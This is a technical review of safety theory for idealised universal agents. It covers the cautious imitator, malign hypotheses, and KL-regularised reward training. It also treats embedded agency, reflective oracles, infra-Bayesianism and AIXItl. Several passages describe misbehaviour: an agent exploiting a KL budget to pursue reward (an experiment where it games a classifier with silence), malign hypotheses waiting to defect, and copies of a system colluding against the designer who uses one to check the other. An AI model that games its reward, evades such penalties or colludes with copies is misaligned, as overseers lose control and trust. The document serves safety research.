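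To keep the true hypothesis in the set, the designer needs an $\alpha$ well below $w$. If $\alpha$ is a fixed fraction of $w$, the bound on queries grows with the fourth power of $1/w$, so each additional bit of complexity in the demonstrator multiplies the bound by 16. Cohen and colleagues suggest an initial period in which the demonstrator makes every decision, which usually raises the true hypothesis's weight quickly. They also give an unfavourable case, in which one hypothesis disagrees with the demonstrator at step 1, another at step 2, and so on, so each observation removes only one hypothesis. Malign hypotheses that first disagree with the demonstrator at different times would produce this case.

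### The exchange over the number of queries

In February 2021, Cohen presented the imitator in an online post, *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. The title refers to the problem of mesa-optimizers, programs that arise inside a learner and pursue their own goals. Cohen wrote that the construction limits what these programs could accomplish, though eliminating them may still be hard in practice.

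In the discussion that followed, Christiano and Kosoy looked for a better estimate of the number of queries. They agreed that if the demonstrator always does the same thing in the same situation, the number depends on the ratio of the malign hypotheses' total weight to the true hypothesis's weight, which is $2^\Delta$. A single query can refute one malign hypothesis with $2^{20}$ times the weight of the truth, because the demonstrator's choice contradicts its first false prediction. If the same weight is split among about a million hypotheses, each as heavy as the truth and each wrong at a different step, the imitator may need about a million queries. Christiano expected the number to grow with the square of the ratio if the demonstrator's choices are partly random, because a false prediction could then consist of many small shifts in probability.

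Christiano gave significant probability to a ratio of $2^{100}$ or more. At one query per second, that many queries would take about $4 \times 10^{22}$ years. He also argued that efficient learning algorithms probably run one hypothesis most of the time, so comparing many could require far more computation. He added that if many such systems were in use, they might all pause to make queries at the same time.

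Kosoy accepted that the ratio could be very large and proposed changing the prior. A hypothesis consists of laws of physics and a bridge rule, which specifies where in the world the percepts come from. Malign hypotheses gain weight relative to the true one by using a shorter bridge rule. Kosoy's prior would choose the physics for simplicity but draw the bridge rule from small random machines with a generous size allowance, so that a shorter bridge rule would give no advantage. Christiano replied that the bridge rule is only one of several ways a prior can be predictably wrong, and that an attacker could exploit whatever gap remained. Kosoy thought most gaps would not help an attacker, because they would change the weights of the malign and true hypotheses by similar amounts. Neither had a theorem bounding the ratio.

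### Staying close to an imitator

An imitator can do no better than the people it imitates, so developers often train it further for reward. To keep the trained system from straying too far, they penalise its Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the imitator. They train language models such as ChatGPT this way. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that the penalty becomes unreliable when the imitator is a Bayesian mixture.

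The direction of the divergence is part of the problem. Training makes the imitator give high probability to what the human does, but doesn't stop it from giving some probability to things the human never does. Suppose the human never unlocks the door, while the imitator and the trained agent both unlock it with 1 per cent probability. The divergence of the human from the imitator is about 0.01 nats, and that of the agent from the imitator is zero. But the divergence of the agent from the human is infinite, because the agent sometimes does something the human never does.

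The main theorem shows that this gap can be large enough for almost any plan. Let $U$ be the agent's utility function and $E$ an event that has just happened for the first time, after the history $h$. For any value $v$ below the best achievable, some policy $\pi$ obtains more than $v$ from then on, and its divergence from the imitator $\xi$ is, in bits, no more than about

$$K(U) + K(E) + K\big(v\,\xi(h)\big) + d$$

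The third term is the length of a program for a number that the search for such a policy needs as input, and $d$ is a small constant for the code of the search. To prove this, Cohen and colleagues pair every hypothesis about the human with a copy that predicts the same behaviour until $E$ and then follows $\pi$. The copy is longer by the number of bits in the formula. Because the two make the same predictions until $E$, observing the human before then does not lower the copy's weight relative to the original's. Golden Handcuffs uses similar copies to make its agent cautious at novel moments. Here the copies leave an agent free to do what it likes at those moments, because the imitator cannot rule out that the human would do the same.

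Suppose the four terms add up to 80 bits, or about 55 nats. An agent with a lifetime budget of 55 nats could behave normally for years, wait for a new event with a short description, and then pursue reward by any means. Over a million actions, the budget averages only 0.000055 nats per action. More training data hardly helps, because the amount of data doesn't appear in the bound. More data only means that more of the simple events have already happened, and Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

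The theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator, so an experiment tested the idea on a language model, Mixtral-8x7B. The model continued a conversation between a teacher and a student. An agent that began as a copy of the model wrote the teacher's lines and earned a reward when a second program classified the student's replies as positive. Each conversation had 256 tokens (short pieces of text), and the agent had a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats.

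The agents learned to say nothing. When the teacher is silent, the student usually is too, and an empty reply counts as neutral, with a reward of 0.5. With a budget of 20 nats, the agent used much of it at the start to establish the silence. After that, Mixtral predicted more silence, so continuing used almost none of the budget. With 10 nats, the agent tried the same strategy with moderate success. In longer conversations with the same total budget, empty lines were about as frequent with 10 nats and more frequent with 20, although the budget per token was smaller.

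Cohen and colleagues asked another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, to compare pairs of conversations. The table shows how often it preferred the version with less training for reward.

| Comparison | Less trained version "better" | Less trained version "more complex" |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral against the 10-nat agent | 84.7 per cent | 71.0 per cent |
| Mixtral against the 20-nat agent | 88.7 per cent | 96.0 per cent |
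| 10-nat agent against the 20-nat agent | 82.3 per cent | 85.7 per cent |

A budget of 10 nats corresponds to behaviour that the imitator would show in about one in $e^{10}$, or 22,000, conversations. Cohen and colleagues find it implausible that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering a student with silence. If they are right, Mixtral treats this simple behaviour as more likely than it is among the people it learned from, and the agent exploited the difference. They did not check this against the training data. The experiment also doesn't confirm the whole theory, because the silence was simple independently of whether it maximised reward. Both language models are much weaker than current ones, and a teacher ignoring a student is far less serious than a catastrophe.

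To fix this, Cohen and colleagues replace the Bayesian imitator with the cautious one from 2021, which never gives an action a higher probability than the human does, as long as the true hypothesis is in its set. Any policy within a given budget of the cautious imitator is then within the same budget of the human, so the agent can't unlock the door if the human never would, whatever reward it expects. When no action fits the budget, the agent has to ask for help.

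The designer must still choose the budget carefully. Suppose the human would cause a certain accident with a probability of one in a billion. An agent within 10 nats of the human can cause it with a probability of up to about 51 per cent, and one within 1 nat, up to about 6 per cent. The remedy also requires $\alpha$ to be well below the weight of the true hypothesis, so a large $\Delta$ again means many requests for help. Nobody yet knows how to approximate the cautious imitator efficiently. A group of separately trained models could stand in for the leading hypotheses, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, because the group might leave out the one hypothesis whose inclusion would have prevented it.

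## Whether the theorems hold for a computable agent inside its world

The cautious imitator is safe only as long as the true hypothesis stays in its set, and the usual bounds on prediction error are finite only if the true environment $\mu$ has positive weight. For a robot in a real warehouse, the true environment includes the robot's own computer, so a correct hypothesis must describe that computer, including the calculations it uses to weigh hypotheses. Researchers disagree about whether any hypothesis can do this, and about how useful the theorems are if none can.

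### Inside and outside the environment

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, compare Alexei, who resembles AIXI, with Emmy, who resembles a real robot. Alexei plays a video game. He affects it only through the controller, learns about it only from the screen, and can hold in his head every game he might be playing. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She is made of the same material as everything else in it, she is much smaller than it, and her decisions are among the facts about it.

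The theorems rely on assumptions that fail for an agent in Emmy's position. The agent has no fixed boundary, since a forklift can damage the robot's memory directly, bypassing its sensors. It cannot store a complete model of the warehouse, because the warehouse contains it. It can also alter itself, and its parts can work against one another. Demski and Garrabrant conclude that the true universe is not among such an agent's hypotheses, which undermines several guarantees.

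Hutter noted in 2003 that a robot may work perfectly until its battery is nearly empty and then stop for good, so it has no time to learn that it must recharge. He concluded that an autonomous robot cannot start from scratch and needs some built-in ability to survive.

### Reasoning about one's own choice

Demski and Garrabrant illustrate another problem with an agent that can take either a 5-dollar or a 10-dollar note. To compare the two, the agent has to work out what would happen if it took each one. If it knows its own program, it may be able to predict that it will take the 10. The probability of taking the 5 is then zero, so the expected value of taking it, which is an average over the cases where that happens, is zero divided by zero.

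An agent that relies on proofs can do worse. Suppose it searches for a proof of a sentence of the form "if I take the 5 I get $x$, and if I take the 10 I get $y$". If it finds a proof of such a sentence with $x > y$, it takes the 5, and otherwise it takes the 10. Let $S$ be the sentence "if I take the 5 I get 5, and if I take the 10 I get 0".

1. If a proof of $S$ exists, the agent finds it and takes the 5.
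2. The first half of $S$ is then true. So is the second half, because logic counts "if A, then B" as true whenever A is false.
3. The agent can therefore prove that a proof of $S$ would make $S$ true.
4. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove this about a sentence can also prove the sentence.

With enough time, the agent finds a proof of $S$ and leaves the 10-dollar note behind. As with a dogmatic prior, the agent never takes the action that would correct its mistake. But no prior caused this mistake, and more thinking or learning does not remove it.

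AIXI avoids the problem because its formula treats actions as free inputs and never predicts them. This also means its hypotheses cannot describe the computer that chooses those actions.

### Why the agent falls outside its own class

AIXI's hypotheses are programs, and no program can compute AIXI's actions. The hypothesis class therefore excludes any world that contains a computer running AIXI, whether that computer belongs to this robot or to another one. Genewein and colleagues list this as a shortcoming of the theory.

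A computable agent can face the same difficulty. Suppose two robots each use a fixed rule to choose one of two doors. Robot 1 earns a reward if they choose the same door, and robot 2 earns one if they choose different doors. If each had an exact model of the other's rule, robot 1 would match robot 2's choice and robot 2 would avoid robot 1's. They cannot both succeed, so at least one of them lacks an exact model of the other's rule.

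The same result holds for an agent with limited resources. If it runs $2^l$ programs for $t$ steps each, it needs about $2^l t$ steps per action, so no program limited to $t$ steps can simulate it.

If $\mu$ is not in the class, the limit $\ln(1/w_\mu)$ is infinite, and the theorem of Veness and colleagues allows errors for as long as the best hypothesis is imperfect. The safety bound for Golden Handcuffs and the prediction bound of Ebtekar and colleagues do not need realizability. Both still assume a system that performs an incomputable calculation exactly, and the safety bound also assumes that nothing overwrites the agent's policy.

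### A version of AIXI that predicts its own actions

In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter study the most direct way of putting AIXI inside its world. Other researchers had usually assumed that it would fail, without proving so. Their agent, joint AIXI, applies Solomonoff's mixture to the whole history, so that each hypothesis $\nu$ predicts the agent's actions as well as its percepts. When the agent considers an action $a$ after the history $h$, it weighs the hypotheses as if it had already seen itself take that action:

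$$w(\nu \mid ha) = w_\nu\,\frac{\nu(ha)}{\xi_U(ha)}$$

Here $\xi_U$ is the mixture over joint histories. It gives every action a positive probability, so the agent never has to divide by zero.

Suppose the warehouse robot has two equally likely hypotheses about a ramp. Under one, the ramp is dangerous and the robot drives down it fast 10 per cent of the time. Under the other, the ramp is safe and the robot drives down it fast 90 per cent of the time. When considering driving fast, ordinary AIXI still gives the ramp a 50 per cent chance of being safe. Joint AIXI raises this to $0.45/(0.45+0.05)$, or 90 per cent, although nobody has tested the ramp. Joint AIXI's reasoning is an example of evidential decision theory, which treats an action as evidence about the world, whereas causal decision theory considers only the action's effects.

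The main negative result concerns an environment in which the reward always equals the action, which is 0 or 1. A person would notice the rule within a few steps. Wyeth and Hutter adapt a 2011 theorem by Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane to show that, for some infinite sequence of actions, the joint mixture never learns the rule reliably. Infinitely often, the probability it assigns to the correct reward falls below some fixed number less than one. If that number were 0.9, a thousand such steps would push the probability of the whole record below $2 \times 10^{-46}$, and the probability would keep falling towards zero. AIXI's ordinary mixture always gives the same record at least a fixed positive probability. Joint AIXI therefore has no dominance bound that covers every sequence of actions.

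Normalising the mixture, which means rescaling the probabilities of the possible next symbols to add up to one, removes this failure. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the normalised mixture eventually predicts every deterministic environment correctly, even when an adversary picks the actions. Since rescaling is enough, the original mixture must be giving substantial probability to the possibility that no further percept arrives, and little to the wrong reward. Martin and colleagues interpret the absence of further percepts as death. On that interpretation, joint AIXI would repeatedly assign an appreciable probability to dying in a harmless environment.

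These proofs let an adversary choose the agent's actions, because Wyeth and Hutter found no useful guarantee about them. The actions need not follow any of the agent's hypotheses, since exact maximisation is a harder computation than any hypothesis performs. Joint AIXI might never produce the harmful sequence, and whether it behaves well on the histories it does produce is an open question. It is also an open question whether normalisation helps in random environments, though Wyeth and Hutter consider this unlikely.

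They also describe a compromise, which is to take a mixture of the environments that the joint hypotheses imply and update their weights only by how well they predicted the percepts. This mixture dominates both the joint mixture and AIXI's ordinary one, so the usual kind of error bound holds for it.

Wyeth and Hutter also assess three earlier designs. They consider AIXI with a reflective oracle an excellent and perhaps underrated approach. Self-AIXI, which is uncertain about its own policy and plans only one step ahead, needs a class of policies that contains an optimal one. In Orseau and Mark Ring's most extreme model, the agent is just a collection of bits in the memory of the machine that computes the universe. The model seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but it assumes so little that Wyeth and Hutter doubt it is a useful theory of intelligence.

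### Reflective oracles

A reflective oracle lets a program predict itself without contradiction. Suppose a program asks the oracle whether the program's own probability of outputting 1 is above one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. A fixed answer of yes or no would be wrong. The oracle avoids this by answering yes or no with equal probability. The program then outputs 1 with a probability of exactly one half, and the oracle's definition permits either answer in that case.

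The robots at the two doors can settle into the same arrangement. If each chooses a door at random, both can have correct beliefs about the other, and neither can gain by changing its policy alone. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium. The grain of truth problem is the general problem of finding a large class of policies that includes the best responses to beliefs about that class. Many early results on it were impossibility proofs.

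*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) solves the problem with policies that can consult a reflective oracle. The class of these policies contains every computable policy and the best policies for every reasonable prior over the class. Each agent's hypotheses therefore include the other agents, so realizability holds again. Bayesian players who know the rules of a repeated game converge to a state in which no player could gain more than a small amount $\varepsilon$ by switching policies. If the rules are unknown, agents that use Thompson sampling converge to such a state in any computable environment.

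Wyeth and colleagues also show that the construction is limit-computable, which means that a program can produce better and better approximations to it, but nobody can tell how good the current one is. AIXI's exact actions may be even harder to compute. But an agent has to act on the approximation it has at the time, and the theorems don't cover the errors in that approximation. The result for unknown games also relies on Thompson sampling, which tries everything. And an equilibrium doesn't guarantee safety, because two robots may both be blocking a fire exit while neither has a reason to change its policy.

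### Universes that contain the agent

Meulemans and colleagues go further in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*. Their agents have hypotheses about universes instead of environments, and each hypothesis describes the agent and everything around it. They use reflective oracles to build a class that includes all computable universes and also those with several such agents. If the true universe is in the class, the agents' predictions converge to the truth, even while all of them are still learning. Each agent can then predict the others correctly while they are predicting it.

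These agents reason evidentially, which changes how they treat copies of themselves. Suppose two agents each choose whether to cooperate. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if neither does. If only one cooperates, it gets nothing and the other gets 5. A causal reasoner defects because it gets more by defecting, whatever the other does. An evidential reasoner who expects the other to make the same choice with probability $p$ values cooperation at $3p$ and defection at $5-4p$, so it cooperates if $p$ is above 5/7, or about 71 per cent.

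The prior raises $p$. A program for a universe with two copies of an agent needs to contain the agent's code only once. If that code takes a million bits, the program is about a million bits shorter than one for an otherwise similar universe with two unrelated agents of the same size, so the prior gives it far more weight. Meulemans and colleagues prove that a universal prior always makes the agent's policy informative about its environment. They present this mainly as a new route to cooperation. It might also matter to a designer who uses one copy of a system to check another, because the copies might cooperate against the designer's wishes.

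Their agents converge to what they call a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent's policy is nearly the best according to its own beliefs. As with door B, those beliefs can be wrong about actions the agent never takes. The construction repairs the agent's predictions about itself and others, but it still requires unlimited computation, and the agent's behaviour still depends on its prior.

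### Hypotheses that leave part of the world open

Infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy developed with Alexander Appel, assumes that the true environment will be missing from the agent's hypothesis class and changes what counts as a hypothesis. The essay *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* explains that a change is necessary because an agent can do well in every environment in its class and still behave absurdly in one outside it.

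Suppose a robot's hypotheses all treat a lamp as random, with fixed probabilities of red and green that depend only on the robot's latest action. One available action wastes one unit of reward per step, and the robot's policy is to choose it until the lamp first breaks the pattern red, green, red, green. The expected number of wasted steps is 2 if the lamp behaves like a fair coin and at most 2.2 for any lamp in the class, so the policy has low regret throughout the class. But if a timer makes the lamp follow this pattern, the robot wastes reward forever. Adding the alternating lamp to the class leaves the same problem with a more complicated pattern. The essay gives the square-free numbers, which are not divisible by any square above 1, as an example of a pattern that a larger class still misses.

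Requiring the best policy for a given prior does not always help. The essay describes a case where observations spell out, in Morse code, a promise of future reward if the agent keeps choosing the wasteful action. Under some priors, the leading explanation of the code becomes that the promise is true. The agent obeys, receives no reward, sees a new promise and obeys again, perhaps for a substantial part of its life, even though no hypothesis in this class contains a permanent trap.

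An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of probability assignments, much like the credal sets that Wyeth and Hutter used to interpret missing probability. It can specify that the long corridor always gives a reward of at least 0.6 and leave everything else open, including what the robot's own computer does. The agent values each policy by its worst result within the set. If the real warehouse fits this description and the agent learns that it does, it can secure about 0.6, whatever produces the rest of its percepts. The agent therefore does not need a hypothesis that describes the true environment in full, only one that the environment satisfies.

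The guarantee covers only what the description covers. If the short corridor gives 0.9 but no learned hypothesis includes this, the robot is not guaranteed more than 0.6. According to the essay, the general guarantees currently provable for infra-Bayesian agents are "pretty weak", though it is plausible that the theory brings a solution closer. The essay also notes that infra-Bayesianism is not meant to solve the problem of traps. A class of environments is learnable only if regret can become small in all of them, which excludes pairs such as Hutter's heaven and hell.

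### A guarantee by proof search

None of these remedies yields an agent that someone could run. Hutter's AIXI*tl* is at least computable. Its candidates are programs of at most $l$ bits that take at most $t$ steps per cycle. In each cycle, a candidate $p$ proposes an action and claims a value $w^p$ for its plan. The agent could simply follow the highest claim, but then a program that exaggerated would win. Hutter therefore admits only programs with a proof that, after every history $h$,

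$$w^p(h) \;\le\; V^p_\xi(h)$$

This means that $p$ never claims more than the value its policy really has in the universal mixture. The agent works as follows.

1. It goes through all strings of $l_P$ bits and keeps the programs for which one of the strings is a valid proof of this inequality.
2. It discards programs longer than $l$ bits. If a remaining program exceeds $t$ steps in some cycle, its claim for that cycle becomes zero.
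3. In every cycle, it runs all remaining programs on the history and takes the action of the one with the highest claim.

Suppose three programs output value claims of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.95, but the 0.95 claim has no proof. The agent follows the program that claims 0.7. Programs with good, provable claims exist because a slow calculation can approximate the best value in the mixture from below. A program can stop that calculation at any point and output the lower bound reached so far.

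Hutter's theorem states that, after every history, AIXI*tl*'s claims are at least as high as those of any program that is within the limits and has a short enough proof. The proof search takes on the order of $l_P^2\, 2^{l_P}$ steps, and each cycle after that takes about $2^l\, t$. With $l_P = 1{,}000$, the search takes about $10^{307}$ steps. With $l = 100$ and $t$ equal to one million, each cycle takes about $1.3 \times 10^{36}$ steps, or 40 billion years on a machine that performs $10^{18}$ steps per second.

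The proofs ensure that no program claims more value than it achieves, but that value is calculated under the mixture. If the mixture comes from a dogmatic prior, a program can prove a high claim for following the dogma. Hutter also notes that a program may act well but be unable to justify its actions within the time allowed, or that its claims may be true but have no short proof. He adds that a program selected for one cycle may have to continue another program's plan, which is as awkward as taking over someone else's chess game.

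AIXI*tl* also shows that realizability can hold and still be of little use. A world that contains a computer running AIXI*tl* is computable, so the mixture gives positive weight to a hypothesis that describes it correctly. But no candidate can work out that hypothesis's predictions by running it, because a candidate has only $t$ steps per cycle and the agent it would have to simulate uses $2^l\, t$.

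### Neural networks as approximate universal predictors

Training a neural network is another way to get from the ideal agent to one that can run. Suppose a network trains on many sequences, each from an environment drawn at random from a prior. The Bayesian mixture achieves the lowest possible average log loss, because the best forecast at any point averages the predictions of the environments that could have produced the sequence so far, weighted by how probable each now is. A network that reaches this loss has learned how to learn, in that it can adapt to a new sequence as it reads even though its weights are fixed.

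*Learning Universal Predictors* (2024) extends this idea towards Solomonoff's prior by training networks on the output of universal Turing machines, with limits on the programs' length and running time. The results suggest that networks can learn universal prediction strategies from such data. The paper also notes that although some networks can in theory carry out any computation, practical training methods can limit what they learn.

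Genewein and colleagues extend the argument to language models. Training on Internet text also minimises this kind of loss over a very broad range of sources, so they suggest viewing it as an approximation to universal prediction with limited resources. They call the wider case that current methods could lead to superintelligence "neither complete nor conclusive", and point to current models' weaknesses in continual learning, very long tasks and robust planning. It is an open question whether models later trained on rewards come to plan as AIXI does. Internet text is also not a sample from Solomonoff's prior, so even a perfectly trained network would approximate some other mixture.

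Even a network that comes very close to the right mixture can fail badly in a rare environment, as Suwandi found for agents that act. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, show the same for pure prediction. If a predictor's average total loss is at most $\eta$ bits above the ideal, its total squared error in an environment $\mu$ is, in the worst case, of the order of

$$K(\mu) + \eta\, 2^{K(\mu)}$$

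They prove that this rate is exact for infinitely many environments.

Their proof shows how long such a failure can last. Suppose the beginning of a sequence has probability $q = 2^{-40}$ in the mixture, and we change the predictor to treat the next $N$ bits of that sequence as coin flips. Each changed prediction adds at most one bit of loss, and a sequence drawn from the mixture reaches the changed predictions with probability at most $q$, so the average loss rises by at most $qN$. If $\eta$ is a thousandth of a bit, $N$ can be about 1.1 billion, and someone in the environment that produces this sequence would get that many useless forecasts in a row.

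The same predictor does well on average. Li and Teng show that its extra squared error is only of order $\eta$ if the environments come from the training prior. If some environments are up to $C$ times as common in use as in training, the bound becomes $\log_2 C + C\eta$, up to a constant factor. For $C = 1{,}000$ and $\eta = 0.001$, this expression is about 11. They suggest that the contrast helps explain why language models score well on benchmarks but can perform poorly in rare situations, and supports adding artificial training data for important but rare tasks.

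To use these bounds, a designer must know $\eta$, which is hard to determine from a finite training set. If the network assigns zero probability to something absent from its training data, the expected value of $\eta$ can be infinite. Li and Teng obtain a finite bound with a weaker measure of approximation. The evidence therefore supports the claim that trained networks resemble Solomonoff's predictor in typical cases. But the resemblance can fail in the rare cases where something goes wrong, which a safety theorem usually has to cover.

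### From running code to a distant ideal

How far a theorem about an ideal agent applies to a real one depends on how much the two have in common. In the discussion of *Modeling versus Implementation*, Kosoy proposed a four-level scale. This report adds the examples in the last column for comparison.

| Level | What the theorem describes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The exact code that runs | A filter that provably deletes every unlock command |
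| 2 | An algorithm that could work in principle and is very close to the code | Kosoy's delegative agent with a small, finite class |
| 3 | An algorithm that inspired the code, while heuristics do much of the work | A group of trained models that stands in for the cautious imitator's hypotheses |
| 4 | An ideal with little direct resemblance to the code | AIXI, Golden Handcuffs and agents with reflective oracles |

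Kosoy explains the third level by comparing Q-learning, which keeps a table of action values, with DQN, which replaces the table with a neural network. AIXI*tl* is computable but belongs near the fourth level, because a robot that needs 40 billion years per action is impractical.

Kosoy adds that closeness to the code is only one consideration, along with how strong the evidence for the formal statement is and how well its assumptions fit the world. The evidence for the results about AIXI is strong because they come with complete proofs. Their weak points are the analogy with built systems and the assumptions, such as a fixed policy that nothing can overwrite.

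One commenter in the discussion thought it unrealistic to expect better than the third or fourth level. Kosoy was more hopeful and suggested ways to include heuristics without losing the proof. A heuristic might have to supply a certificate with each suggestion, as programs must in AIXI*tl*. Alternatively, a designer might prove that the whole system never does worse than some simple policy, such as doing nothing, whatever the heuristic suggests. Such a guarantee would cover a trained network that nobody understands, but so far it is only a proposal.

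In *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety* (2026), Wyeth defends the use of ideals that are far from real systems. He thinks AIXI assumes about the right amount of access to a system. It plans with a learned predictor that nobody can read, and pretrained networks have turned out to be roughly like that, with probabilities that their developers can access. He also thinks objections from embedded agency have lost some force, because AI systems currently contribute to their own improvement mainly by speeding up software engineering, rather than by rewriting themselves in the way that makes Löb's theorem a problem. Engineers can also use the ideal to choose which features to aim for, such as short planning horizons or caution about ambiguous evidence.

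Wyeth acknowledges that later training for reward produces a policy without visible planning, so the AIXI picture may overstate how much access people have. In reply to a comment, he added that statements about AIXI hold for real systems only asymptotically at best. He therefore hopes to transfer only guarantees that tolerate constant factors, and thinks more about controlling such systems than about giving them the right values. This requirement is demanding even for Golden Handcuffs, where underestimating $C$ by ten bits makes $L$ about a thousand times too small.

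The commenter's main objection was that AIXI has its goal by definition, so the theory misses inner misalignment, in which training produces a system that pursues something other than the reward. Wyeth sees malign hypotheses as a partial counterpart, since an agent with a false belief about where reward comes from can appear to have the wrong goal. He also argues that networks that generalise well across many tasks should come to generalise somewhat like AIXI, and that redirecting their goals might damage their abilities too. He remains unsure, especially about a system that reflects on its own place in the world. No theorem in this debate shows that a trained system will keep maximising reward.

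AIXI Labs has built its research programme on this hope. It wants to make the case for catastrophic risk more rigorous, develop safety arguments for variants of AIXI, and then adapt the resulting methods to agents based on language models and test them there. One critic replied that AIXI solves the wrong problem, because developers use reward to get the behaviour they want and choose training methods in which this keeps working, such as short episodes after pretraining on human text. AIXI maximises the reward itself, so its failure to behave as intended may reveal little about systems that developers select for behaving as intended. Another reader worried that successful work on AIXI could make dangerous systems more capable. The group answered that it would, if anything, advise against training language models to be more like AIXI. It expects agents that keep learning over long periods to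 become more like AIXI as they grow more powerful, but acknowledges that it has not yet made this claim rigorous and does not know how close the resemblance would be.
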